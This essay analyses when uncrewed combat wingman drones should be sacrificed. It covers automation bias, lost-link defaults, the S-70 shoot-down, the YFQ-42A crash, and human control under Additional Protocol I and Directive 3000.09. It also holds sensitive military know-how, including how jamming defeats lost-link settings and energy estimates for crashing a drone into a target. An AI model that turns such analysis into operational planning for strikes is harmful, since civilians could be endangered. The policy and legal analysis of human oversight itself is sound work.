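In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated monitor that was usually right. When the monitor failed to flag an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Students with the monitor also often followed its wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

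Professional training does not remove the problem seen in students. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots made both kinds of error. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and had not planned to test it.

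In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also identified other causes, including a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. A pilot deciding whether to sacrifice an uncrewed wingman may have a similar amount of time and will also be under threat.

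Automation bias tends to make pilots repeat the software's errors, so it does not by itself predict whether they will sacrifice too many wingmen or too few. A trusting pilot will sacrifice too many if the software overstates the chance that a one-way flight will succeed, and too few if it overstates the wingman's chance of getting home. A missed warning is more likely to lead to too many losses than too few. If a pilot relies on a fuel alert that never comes, a circling wingman may pass its point of no return and be lost without the pilot having decided to sacrifice it.

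Software that could give such advice is already in development. Roza reports in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots* that Collins Aerospace designed software to calculate a pilot's odds of completing a mission from the threats and the aircraft available. A modest error in that figure could reverse the decision on whether to send an aircraft one way, because the threshold for doing so is very sensitive to the odds. Pilots would still be tempted to rely on a single figure in a fight.

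Pilots may also trust the software too little. Penney quotes an Air Force operator who thought CCAs were "not much farther along than PowerPoint" as something to take to war. A pilot who expects a wingman to be useless in the next fight may see less reason to save it, but may also doubt that it can complete a difficult one-way mission. Pilots' views will change as they gain experience. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said the service will watch how aircrews respond to the aircraft as well as how the aircraft perform.

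### Attachment to the aircraft

Some soldiers keep sending robots towards bombs despite a fondness that could make them reluctant to lose one. For her doctoral study, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists. Many described their robots partly as tools and partly as something like a pet or a teammate. They gave the robots names, and some felt sad or angry when an explosion destroyed one. They told Carpenter that these feelings did not affect their work.

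Attachment to a robot changed a decision in at least one reported case. In 2007 Joel Garreau of The Washington Post described a test in Arizona of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost a leg each time and dragged itself on, until the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane. But the colonel was under no threat, and nobody's life depended on the robot continuing.

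Attachment to a wingman would make a fighter pilot too reluctant to lose it, but the effect is probably small. A bomb-disposal team carries the same robot for months, repairs it and sees it take blasts meant for people. A fighter pilot will leave upkeep to maintenance crews and may rarely fly with the same wingman twice. The wingman will often be many kilometres away, and the pilot will see it as a symbol on a display. Carpenter also relied on self-reports, and someone who had hesitated to risk a robot might not have admitted it.

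Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, wants pilots to be able to question a language model after a flight about what the autonomy did and why. This should help them learn when to trust the autonomy. Regular conversations in training might also make each aircraft seem more like a colleague, especially if it kept its own history and voice. The Air Force could reduce that risk by using one voice for the whole fleet.

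In a fight, the pilot's own danger will probably outweigh any fondness for the wingman, so pilots under fire are more likely to err by sacrificing aircraft too readily. On a quiet patrol, the more likely error is failing to notice that a wingman has passed its fuel limit. Both predictions rest on studies of other people working with other machines. Researchers could test them cheaply in a simulator by giving pilots wingmen of different stated values and counting how many they lose.

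### What the pilot would need to see

To choose between a return and a one-way mission, a pilot needs to know how much fuel the wingman has beyond what it needs to get home, whether it is receiving orders, how likely each mission is to succeed, and how much time remains. Cropsey's warning applies here, because four wingmen would add sixteen of these readings to a crowded cockpit. The display would have to hide them until a decision was approaching and then show one aircraft at a time.

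Fuel is the easiest factor to judge. Jobe said in 2022 that automatic route and fuel planning was already good, so the software should be able to convert the fuel margin into minutes the aircraft can circle. It would have to show which runway it assumed and whether the minutes included the reserve. A pilot who sees "five minutes" without knowing that this includes the reserve may think there are another five in reserve.

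The pilot's display should show more about the link than a green light. It should give the age of the wingman's last message and not show an old position as current, because at 790 km/h the aircraft covers about 13 km in a minute. It should also confirm that the wingman has accepted the latest order. If someone at headquarters must approve the loss of the aircraft, the pilot also needs to see the state of the link to headquarters.

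The time left to decide is the time until the earliest of several deadlines, minus the time the order takes. Suppose a wingman can circle for five more minutes, but the aircraft relaying its messages will leave in three, and headquarters takes one minute to answer. The pilot has two minutes to make the request, even though the fuel display shows five. The screen should show this two-minute countdown and, beside it, what the wingman will do if the pilot does nothing.

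The chance of success is the hardest to display honestly, because the software has to estimate it from incomplete information about the enemy. Faster intelligence would help. In the war with Iran, a small American team used AI tools to turn top-secret warnings of threats into a form it could send to cockpits. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told senators that this took two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes, according to Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026). If a pilot had five minutes to decide, only the faster warning could arrive in time to change the estimate, and it would still omit threats that no one had detected.

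The display should therefore show a range. In the earlier example, a one-way flight had to improve the chance of success by at least a quarter of the wingman's chance of getting home, or 17.5 percentage points if that chance was 70 per cent. Software that estimated an improvement of 20 points would recommend the one-way flight. But suppose the chance of getting home could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, and the improvement anywhere from 10 to 30 points. The required improvement would then be between 12.5 and 22.5 points, and the actual improvement could be above or below it. A pilot who saw only the recommendation would not know that it was almost as likely to be wrong as right.

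In such a case, the display might help most by showing which fact would settle the choice, such as whether a particular missile battery is still working. The pilot may have just seen that battery fire. If nobody can find out in time, the display could mark the choice as unclear while the wingman stays on a course from which it can still return.

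## What happens when the link fails or the aircraft surprises its pilot

When an uncrewed wingman and the person commanding it cannot exchange messages, a state called lost link, the aircraft follows its software's default. Someone has to choose that default before take-off, and the choice partly determines whether the air force may lose the aircraft.

### The script on older drones

A conventional uncrewed aircraft follows a fixed script when it loses its link. It might climb to recover the signal, circle at a chosen point and then fly home along a set route. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires MQ-9 Reaper crews to prepare this script, called the emergency mission, before the flight and check its status at least once an hour. On a long flight home, pilots must also delete each waypoint after passing it, since an outdated script could send the aircraft back the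 way it came.

The same manual forbids crews from deliberately flying past "bingo fuel", the amount that gets the aircraft back to base with its normal reserve. These procedures are all based on the assumption that the Air Force wants the Reaper back.

Scripts for a lost link do not always work. In September 2017, a crew took over an MQ-1B Predator about 16 hours into a mission and lost contact within a minute. The pilot's preset route should have brought it back. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched along that route but could not locate the aircraft with any certainty. Nobody found the wreckage or learned why the link had failed.

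A link can also fail in only one direction. *UAS Lost Link*, a notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries its status back. In another Predator accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, the uplink had recovered, but the crew believed that both links had failed and that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. The aircraft was still responding to the controls, with its throttle at idle, a setting at which an aircraft has to descend to hold its speed.

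Links can fail without enemy action. The U.S. Air Force lost a $10.3 million MQ-9 after another MQ-9 on the ground, transmitting at high power, drowned out its signal during the landing approach. The pilot had already switched off the equipment for the other link.

### Return, hold, continue or ditch

Designers of an uncrewed wingman have more choices, because its mission autonomy can continue a task unsupervised. DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for ‘tethered’ and ‘untethered’ CCA drone operations* reports that in 2023 Major General Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center, was still asking whether a wingman should go straight back to base or move to where it could reconnect. Dertien was thinking of test flights over the United States, where safety came first. At the same event, Major General Jobe said the Air Force expected jamming in combat to cut people off from these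 aircraft, and had used mission planning, rules of engagement and autonomy to keep them "effective in the fight" when that happened.

Jobe's answer implies that some wingmen will continue. Neither officer explained who would choose the default for a particular flight, or whether that person would need authority to expend the aircraft.

| Default | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the task | What an enemy gains by jamming |
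|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Comes home if it has the fuel | Abandoned | Sends the wingman away without firing |
| Hold, then return | Comes home only if the wait is short enough | Delayed, then perhaps abandoned | Uses up its fuel and makes its position predictable |
| Continue | Faces the danger of the original plan | May still succeed | Prevents the pilot from calling it back |
| Ditch | Certain loss | Abandoned | Destroys the wingman without firing |

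Holding can turn a return flight into a one-way flight, even though it looks cautious. The CATS Warrior has a listed range of 700 km, including a 70 km reserve. Suppose its default is to circle for ten minutes and then go home. If the link fails 200 km out, the aircraft could circle for more than 17 minutes and still return without touching the reserve. If the link fails 300 km out, the ten-minute hold brings it down about 30 km short of its base, even after it burns the whole reserve. A safer instruction would be to circle until ten minutes pass or the fuel margin runs out, whichever comes first.

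If wingmen continue after losing the link, the force accepts losses that nobody approves one by one. Suppose jamming cuts off 40 of 100 wingmen on their way to a target. If all 40 turn round and get home, the force loses none of them and gains nothing. If all 40 continue, with the invented chances used earlier for a return flight (50 per cent success, 70 per cent survival), 20 succeed and 12 are lost. The 20 successes may justify losing 12 aircraft, but the planner who set the default accepted those losses before take-off, without knowing which aircraft they would be.

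The losses would also tend to happen at the same time, because one jammer can cut off a whole formation. A commander who had authorized five losses in a day, and had 20 wingmen set to continue the mission after losing the link, should expect to lose about six if jamming reached all of them. The limit would do little to control losses unless planners had counted the expected losses from these default settings against it.

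Ditching makes sense mainly when the aircraft can't reach a runway or the enemy is likely to capture it intact. The FAA notice requires flight termination, meaning a deliberate end to the flight, if nobody can establish a link. That rule protects people and other aircraft in civil airspace. In combat, the same rule would let a jammer bring down an undamaged wingman, so a planner would probably want the software to try everything else first.

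The best default therefore changes during the flight. A wingman might return if it loses the link on the way out, continue if it loses the link after the pilot has confirmed the task, and ditch in a chosen empty area only when no landing site is within reach. Law and weapons policy may rule out continuing an attack without a link, but a decoy or a jammer could fly on without attacking anyone.

### The Russian S-70

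If the default fails, the last resort may be to shoot the aircraft down. That is probably what happened to a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone as big as a fighter, over eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes footage of two condensation trails, one behind the other, and a streak of smoke that leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one in front. The wreckage fell near Kostyantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory. Kyiv Post (2024) found that images of the falling aircraft left no doubt it was the S-70.

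The attacker's identity is less certain. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported on the first day that Ukrainian forces said they had shot down a Russian warplane. Most later accounts blame a Russian Su-57 fighter, a type Russia had paired with the S-70 in trials. But Jennings cautioned in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for Janes, that the video was not clear enough to identify the fighter.

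The motive is also inferred. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian media that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort fighter had shot it down for safety. The wreckage appeared to include part of a glide bomb, which suggests a combat mission, though such a mission could also have been a test. Analysts who spoke to the BBC thought the Russians had lost control, perhaps because of Ukrainian jamming, and it was widely assumed that they destroyed the drone to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* appeared.

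If secrecy was the motive, the shot came late. The BBC put the incident about 20 km from the front line. A drone flying straight across at 800 km/h would cover that distance in 90 seconds, so if the decision had come two minutes earlier, the wreckage might have fallen on Russian-held ground. Ukrainian investigators were soon examining it, and one aviation expert judged that the aircraft was not very stealthy because photographs showed a round engine nozzle and many rivets. The wreckage also landed on a house and set it on fire. Whoever is responsible for ordering such a shot needs to have the authority before the aircraft goes astray and to know what lies underneath.

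### Whether software may choose the sacrifice

A wingman's software might also sacrifice the aircraft while working as its designers intended. If an enemy battery fires a missile at a crewed fighter, the wingman could fly between the missile and the fighter, or present the missile with a closer and brighter radar target.

There may be no time to ask the pilot. If a missile travels at one kilometre per second and is 40 km away, it arrives in 40 seconds. A wingman 5 km from the right position, flying at 790 km/h, needs about 23 seconds to get there. That leaves the pilot about 17 seconds to notice the missile, choose a wingman and send the order, while trying to evade.

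Public statements touch on this case but don't settle it. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), an article on the law of war, describes Anduril's Fury and similar wingmen as designed to draw fire. According to the article, a pilot who doesn't have to dodge missiles has more time to check a target. Aita lists decoy work as a possible role for China's FH-97A drone. Shield AI, one of the companies writing mission autonomy software for the American aircraft, advertises software that can "respond to unexpected conditions" and finish a mission without human intervention, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

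No official has publicly said whether the software may decide by itself to sacrifice the aircraft to a missile. The US Air Force has promised human control only over weapons.

Nobody would have to write an explicit rule for the software to behave this way. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains how designers can train software by rewarding good outcomes and giving different outcomes different values, so that it learns to trade risk against reward. Suppose they count the loss of a wingman as 1 and the loss of a fighter as *w*. A shielding manoeuvre raises the wingman's chance of being lost from 10 to 70 per cent and cuts the fighter's from 30 to 10 per cent. Software that minimized the expected loss would make the manoeuvre when:

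0.2 × *w* > 0.6, or *w* > 3

An F-35 costs about as much as four $25 million wingmen. Based on price alone, *w* is therefore about 4, and the software would sacrifice the wingman. With a $50 million wingman, *w* is about 2, and the software would leave the fighter exposed unless the designers had raised *w* to account for the pilot's life.

The engineer who chose *w* would have largely made the decision months before the flight, perhaps without thinking of it as authority to expend the aircraft. Training may not reproduce the intended value exactly, and JAPCC warns that incomplete data can teach software to make dangerous decisions. A commander who delegates this choice should know the value of *w* and have seen how the software behaves in simulated attacks.

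It would be more sensible for the pilot to decide in advance and the software to choose the moment. Before entering the defended area, the pilot could allow one named wingman to shield the formation for the next ten minutes. The software could then react within the 17 seconds, and someone with the authority to accept the loss would already have done so.

### A wrong turn, or a clever one

A pilot who sees a wingman swing towards a missile battery may not know whether it is protecting the formation or has malfunctioned. Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, faced a mild version of this problem in autumn 2025. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, describes the first live flight of a CCA under the autonomy software that all versions share. The YFQ-42A had to hold a set altitude and speed inside an area on a map, and the software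 had to decide which way to turn to stay inside.

The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. Search stepped in and commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout.

An ordinary autopilot follows rules, so a pilot can assume that unexpected behaviour is a fault. The new software looks for solutions that its operator may not have thought of, and according to Search, some of its surprises will be correct. If a wingman is patrolling a rectangle and one corner becomes unavailable, a person would probably follow the new boundary, but the software might cut across to cover more ground. A pilot who overrides every such move gets little from the autonomy, and Search argues that the Air Force might as well buy remotely controlled drones or missiles.

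The argument is reasonable, but the turn in the test does not support it, because Search judged the turn to be wrong. Search gives no example from a live flight of the software surprising the pilot and turning out to be right. Other officers put more weight on predictability. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports a panel's view that every crew in a large formation must be able to trust the wingmen to stay in their assigned airspace and keep their distance. Penney wanted aircraft that do what is "needed and expected", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*.

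These views conflict less if the Air Force separates the limits from the tactics. A wingman could choose an odd route within its own airspace but not leave it, and could choose how to confuse a radar but not pass its point of no return. The pilot would then know at once that crossing a limit was a fault, whatever tactic the software was using.

Inside the limits, the pilot still has only seconds to judge whether a surprising move is a fault. Suppose 20 of every 100 surprising moves are faults, and a pilot under pressure recognizes 80 per cent of the faults but also mistakes 30 per cent of the good moves for faults. That pilot would override 16 faults and 24 good moves, so most overrides would be mistakes, and four faults would continue.

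Overriding may still be right, because missing a fault and overriding needlessly have different consequences. Near other aircraft, a missed fault could cause a collision, while a needless override might lose only a better view of the target. If the wingman is far ahead of the formation, the pilot can wait before deciding. But if it is shielding the fighter, a needless override could get the pilot killed.

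Search wants simulators to produce a map of how reliable the software is at each task, so that operators can work from probabilities instead of instinct. This would help if the map stayed current. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen hopes to fly, report problems and have improved software the next day, according to Cantwell. Each update could then change the software's normal behaviour. Search also says that software with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still fail because of a bug in the latest update.

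The planned heading in Search's test suggests a better response for a pilot in doubt, because it made the aircraft safe without anyone having to work out why it had turned. In combat, each wingman could have a similar heading that keeps it clear of the formation and within reach of home, which the pilot could command with one press.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

That response would not have helped the YFQ-42A that crashed shortly after take-off from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) gives the time as about 1 p.m. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody.

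The company and the Air Force investigated together and traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that engineers changed the software and technical authorities endorsed the changes after further evaluation. Flights resumed on 20 May, the day before the announcement, according to Defense One (2026). The announcement did not give the size of the error or describe the new code.

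Weight and balance matter because the same movement of a control surface turns a light aircraft faster than a heavy one, and a shift in the centre of gravity changes how easily the nose rises or falls. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander said the fault lay in a new autopilot for hard, fighter-like manoeuvres. The autopilot has to limit each command so that the manoeuvre does not overstress the aircraft, and adjust those limits with speed. It had flown about 43 sorties, compared with nearly 700,000 for the company's standard autopilot.

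One crash in 43 flights is too little evidence to estimate a loss rate. It is consistent with a true rate from less than 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the repair should have lowered that rate. A commander who needs to know how likely the wingman is to return will have to wait for many more flights.

The fault was in the flight autonomy, not in the mission autonomy that other companies write, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). A pilot who sees a wingman lurch cannot tell which of the two is responsible. A new order may correct a poor choice by the mission software, but an autopilot working from the wrong aircraft weight may fly the new order just as badly.

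Colonel Helfrich said the response to the crash supported the Air Force's decision to accept risk in testing "instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. That reasoning is fair for a fault that testers found and fixed. But nobody chose to lose this aircraft, and a force that counts such accidents as acceptable attrition could overlook a defect in all its wingmen.

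### Taking back the order

A pilot withdraws an order to give up a wingman by sending a second order. The wingman has to receive the new order, check that it is genuine, plan a route home and confirm. The link may fail while the aircraft still has enough fuel to return.

Suppose the Warrior has to turn back by 315 km to get home, but enemy jamming begins 200 km out. Once the aircraft enters the jamming, the pilot can't recall it. For almost nine more minutes, it could still turn round and get home, but only if its own software makes the turn. Any final check with a headquarters therefore has to happen before the jamming starts, when the information about the target is older.

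The pilot may cause the same problem deliberately. Radio signals can reveal a stealthy aircraft, so a wingman may have to keep radio silence, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes. The pilot's workload can have a similar effect. Search describes a hypothetical case in which a pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter can send a wingman only one command every five minutes. The Warrior would fly 66 km in that time.

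If an enemy jams only the direct radio link, the pilot might still recall the wingman through a second route, such as the satellite link in the spring 2026 test with a parked F-35. A strong jammer close to the wingman could block both links.

Alternatively, the order could expire unless the pilot renews it. If the Warrior needed a renewal every two minutes, it would fly at most 26 km after losing the link before turning for home. It would keep its reserve as long as the link failed before about 289 km. However, an enemy could cancel the mission by jamming, which is the weakness of any default that sends the aircraft home. As with a time limit on a pilot's permission, this weakness is easier to accept for a wingman on its way to crash into a target than for a decoy protecting a crew.

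The software could also check for a reason to cancel. A pilot could tell a wingman to sacrifice itself to attack a radar only if the radar is still transmitting when it arrives, and otherwise to turn back before its point of no return. This covers only changes that someone anticipated, and the wingman's sensors would not detect a ceasefire.

A pilot who sends a recall and gets no reply cannot tell whether the wingman missed the message or received it but could not answer. The crew of the Predator whose uplink had recovered guessed wrong about a similar silence. Until the wingman reappears, the formation has to keep clear of both the wingman's route to the target and its route home.

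## When giving up the aircraft is also an attack: law and weapons policy

The law of armed conflict protects civilians and their property, not an air force's own aircraft, so a commander who loses an uncrewed wingman used as a decoy or sensor has mainly made a decision about property and risk. If the commander instead has the wingman flown into a target, that is a use of force with the aircraft as the weapon, and the rules on attacks apply in full, whether the aircraft cost $2 million or $30 million.

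### Losing a decoy or a sensor

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and India are not parties to it, but the United States accepts similar rules on precautions as customary law. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Flying an unarmed wingman towards a missile battery to draw its fire is not such an act. The Protocol also lists decoys among the lawful ways to mislead an enemy.

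A decoy that imitated an airliner could break the law, because the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning civilian status. Such a decoy would also make air defence crews more likely to fire at real airliners.

Even when nobody is attacking, Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and reasonable precautions in air operations to avoid civilian losses. A planner who uses a decoy to draw missiles should therefore consider where the missiles and the wreckage will fall, and should choose an approach over open ground if it would work as well as one over a town.

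### Flying the aircraft into a target

Suppose a pilot wants to crash a wingman into an enemy radar beside a village. Under the principle of distinction, the radar must be a military objective, and Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on the attack to do everything feasible to verify that it is. The Protocol also forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

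Test data show how close a missile lands to its aiming point and how far its fragments fly. Nobody has published such data for a wingman, and the effects of its impact would vary from flight to flight. A CATS Warrior weighing 1.6 tonnes and flying at 790 km/h has about 39 megajoules of kinetic energy, equal to the energy of 9 kg of TNT. Each 100 kg of jet fuel left on board holds about 4,300 megajoules, over a hundred times as much, though a fire releases it far more slowly than an explosion. The danger to a house beside the radar therefore depends heavily on how much fuel remains, which depends on how far the aircraft has flown and how long it has circled.

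The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The wingman's price does not count in this comparison. An air force may want to keep the wreck out of enemy hands, but it can usually do that by crashing the aircraft on empty ground.

Even a proportionate attack requires precautions. If another aircraft could destroy the radar with a small guided bomb that endangers fewer villagers, the pilot should leave the attack to that aircraft if feasible. If a different radar in open country offers a similar military advantage, the pilot should attack that one instead. Civilians are also entitled to a warning unless circumstances rule it out, as they often would when the radar could drive away. The wingman does have one advantage over most bombs, because it can circle while someone checks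 the village and can pull away in the last few seconds.

Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In the Lieber Institute article, Davit Khachatryan, a researcher in international law, argues that attackers can meet this duty only if the operator can reliably override the machine. He wants guaranteed limits on how long an override takes to work under jamming.

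Requiring a reliable override in every case would be too strict, since air forces lawfully use many missiles that nobody can recall. But a short-range missile may arrive in under a minute, while a Warrior needs about 46 minutes to reach a target 600 km away. Some cruise missiles fly for as long, usually towards fixed targets such as bridges. In 46 minutes, a lorry park may fill with refugees. A reliable override therefore matters most on long flights towards targets that can move or places that can fill with people.

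### When a reusable aircraft becomes a munition

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For a reusable wingman, reviewers would probably examine the missiles and the software that aims them, but would have little reason to consider the effects of the airframe hitting the ground with fuel on board.

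Using the aircraft as a munition needs its own review. The reviewers would have to know how accurately the wingman dives when an enemy jams its navigation, how far fire spreads with different amounts of fuel on board, whether unfired missiles would explode, and how late the aircraft can pull away.

A pilot who once improvises by crashing an uncrewed aircraft into a target to save a crew has probably not triggered Article 36, which covers weapons and methods of warfare that a state develops or adopts. The pilot must still follow the rules on attacks, but would have no data on the aircraft's effects when applying them. The published concept for the Warrior already includes crashing it into a target as a fallback, so its users could hardly call such a crash improvised. They would do better to test and review the aircraft as a munition before any squadron flies it.

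Software updates can also make a review out of date. Khachatryan recommends a new review when the firmware or training data changes, or when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly in service. This would be hard to do if the US experimental unit flies improved software the next day, as it hopes to. Automated tests might be enough for an update that changes only fuel planning, but an update that changes how the wingman recognizes a radar should go back to the lawyers.

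### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop" either. Under the 2023 directive, a commander could therefore exercise the required judgement before take-off, by choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target.

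The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not.

The category therefore depends on who selects the target, not on who flies the aircraft. A wingman can plan its own route and time its own dive and still be semi-autonomous. SETA's *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons* quotes Anduril describing its aircraft's operator as "on the loop", meaning the operator watches and can intervene. An aircraft described this way could fall into either category, because the operator may or may not have selected the target.

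| Use of the wingman | Probable treatment under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Flies unarmed as a decoy or sensor | Outside the directive | No |
| Jams radars that its software selects | Autonomous, but using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Crashes into a radar that the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Crashes into any radar it finds transmitting in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
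| Rams a missile heading for a crewed fighter while an operator can intervene | Supervised defence of a crewed aircraft | No |

In a senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. A wingman with both kinds of software mode needs the review even if its pilots always select the targets themselves.

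The last row of the table is relevant to wingmen that shield a fighter. The directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment. A wingman that merely flies into a missile's path probably engages no target, so American weapons policy would let software sacrifice an aircraft this way without senior review.

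A previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions or targets change enough to take it outside the earlier approval. A semi-autonomous wingman does not need one merely because a pilot will now crash it into selected targets. But commanders must use such systems in a way that is consistent with their design, testing and training, which would be hard if nobody had tested the wingman as a munition. The directive also excludes "unarmed platforms", although a pilot could crash an unarmed wingman into a target. It seems sensible to treat the aircraft as a weapon once someone plans to hit something with it, but the directive does not address this case.

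The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending and complained that people routinely confused categories of weapon. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement was public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

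The Pentagon could have revised it without announcing the change, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Senate bill in June would have made "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal condition for planning attacks with AI, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill did not explain what that judgment would involve.

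Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Programmes also may not always follow Pentagon guidance on AI closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

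### Whether wingmen raise the standard for pilots

Wingmen could also change what the law requires of the crews they protect. Khachatryan starts from the point that Article 57 requires diligence, not success, and that lawyers judge diligence by the information reasonably available at the time. A pilot dodging missiles may have only seconds to check a target, so the law tolerates some mistakes it would not tolerate from someone with more time.

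If a wingman draws missiles away and sends back a clearer picture, the pilot can stay on course, look for civilians, attack from a different angle or call off the attack. A mistake that was once unavoidable may then be one a reasonable pilot should have caught. Khachatryan calls this the "accountability paradox", because the pilot is safer but has fewer excuses for error.

The legal reasoning is sound, but the benefit to the pilot is unproven. Khachatryan himself calls for trials with jamming, decoys and civilians nearby. In the German simulator experiment, most pilots who delegated attacks to their drones could not recall what defences they had met. A wingman may therefore deliver more information than its pilot can use. A fair judgement would depend on what the pilot could take in, not on everything the network recorded.

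Taken further, the argument suggests that a commander may sometimes have to risk a machine to protect civilians. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations, and crew safety is a strong military consideration. During the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO aircraft often stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, which could prevent crews from verifying targets by eye. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying that high but held that commanders still had to take practicable steps to identify civilians.

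With no crew at risk, the main reason to keep a wingman at high altitude is the value of the aircraft. Suppose each building on a target list has a 10 per cent chance of sheltering civilians. Sensors at high altitude would detect any civilians present 40 per cent of the time. Sending a wingman in low would raise that to 90 per cent, but the defences would shoot it down on one flight in five.

Over 100 attacks, ten buildings would hold civilians. Low flights would reveal nine of them instead of four but would lose 20 wingmen, or four for each additional building spared. That is $100 million per building if each aircraft costs $25 million, and $10 million if each costs $2.5 million. The law sets no price above which a precaution stops being feasible. A commander with only six wingmen left before a larger battle could reasonably argue for never risking one, but that would be hard to justify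 with hundreds of cheap ones available.

There are good objections to such a duty. A wingman that is lost cannot help identify civilians on later missions. A low pass may also provoke the defences into firing over the homes it was meant to protect. An air force that buys wingmen would face a stricter standard than an enemy that does not, so it might be tempted to leave their sensors off. However, the law already requires more of an attacker who knows more, and deliberately avoiding knowledge would be hard to reconcile with the obligation to take constant care. Planners who remove an expensive sensor before a dangerous mission to limit the cost of a loss should therefore consider whether they are also removing a precaution.

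The commander can usually avoid losing an aircraft by postponing or cancelling the attack. The law therefore probably never requires anyone to give up a wingman, but it may forbid an attack unless the commander is willing to risk one. The choice is hardest when delay would also lead to civilian deaths, for example when the target is a launcher about to fire at a city.

### People below and neutral states

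If a wingman on a one-way mission endangers everyone within an assumed area of 2,000 square metres when it crashes, a crash in a city with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre would endanger ten people on average. Over farmland with 20 inhabitants per square kilometre, the average would be 0.04, which is lower by a factor of 250.

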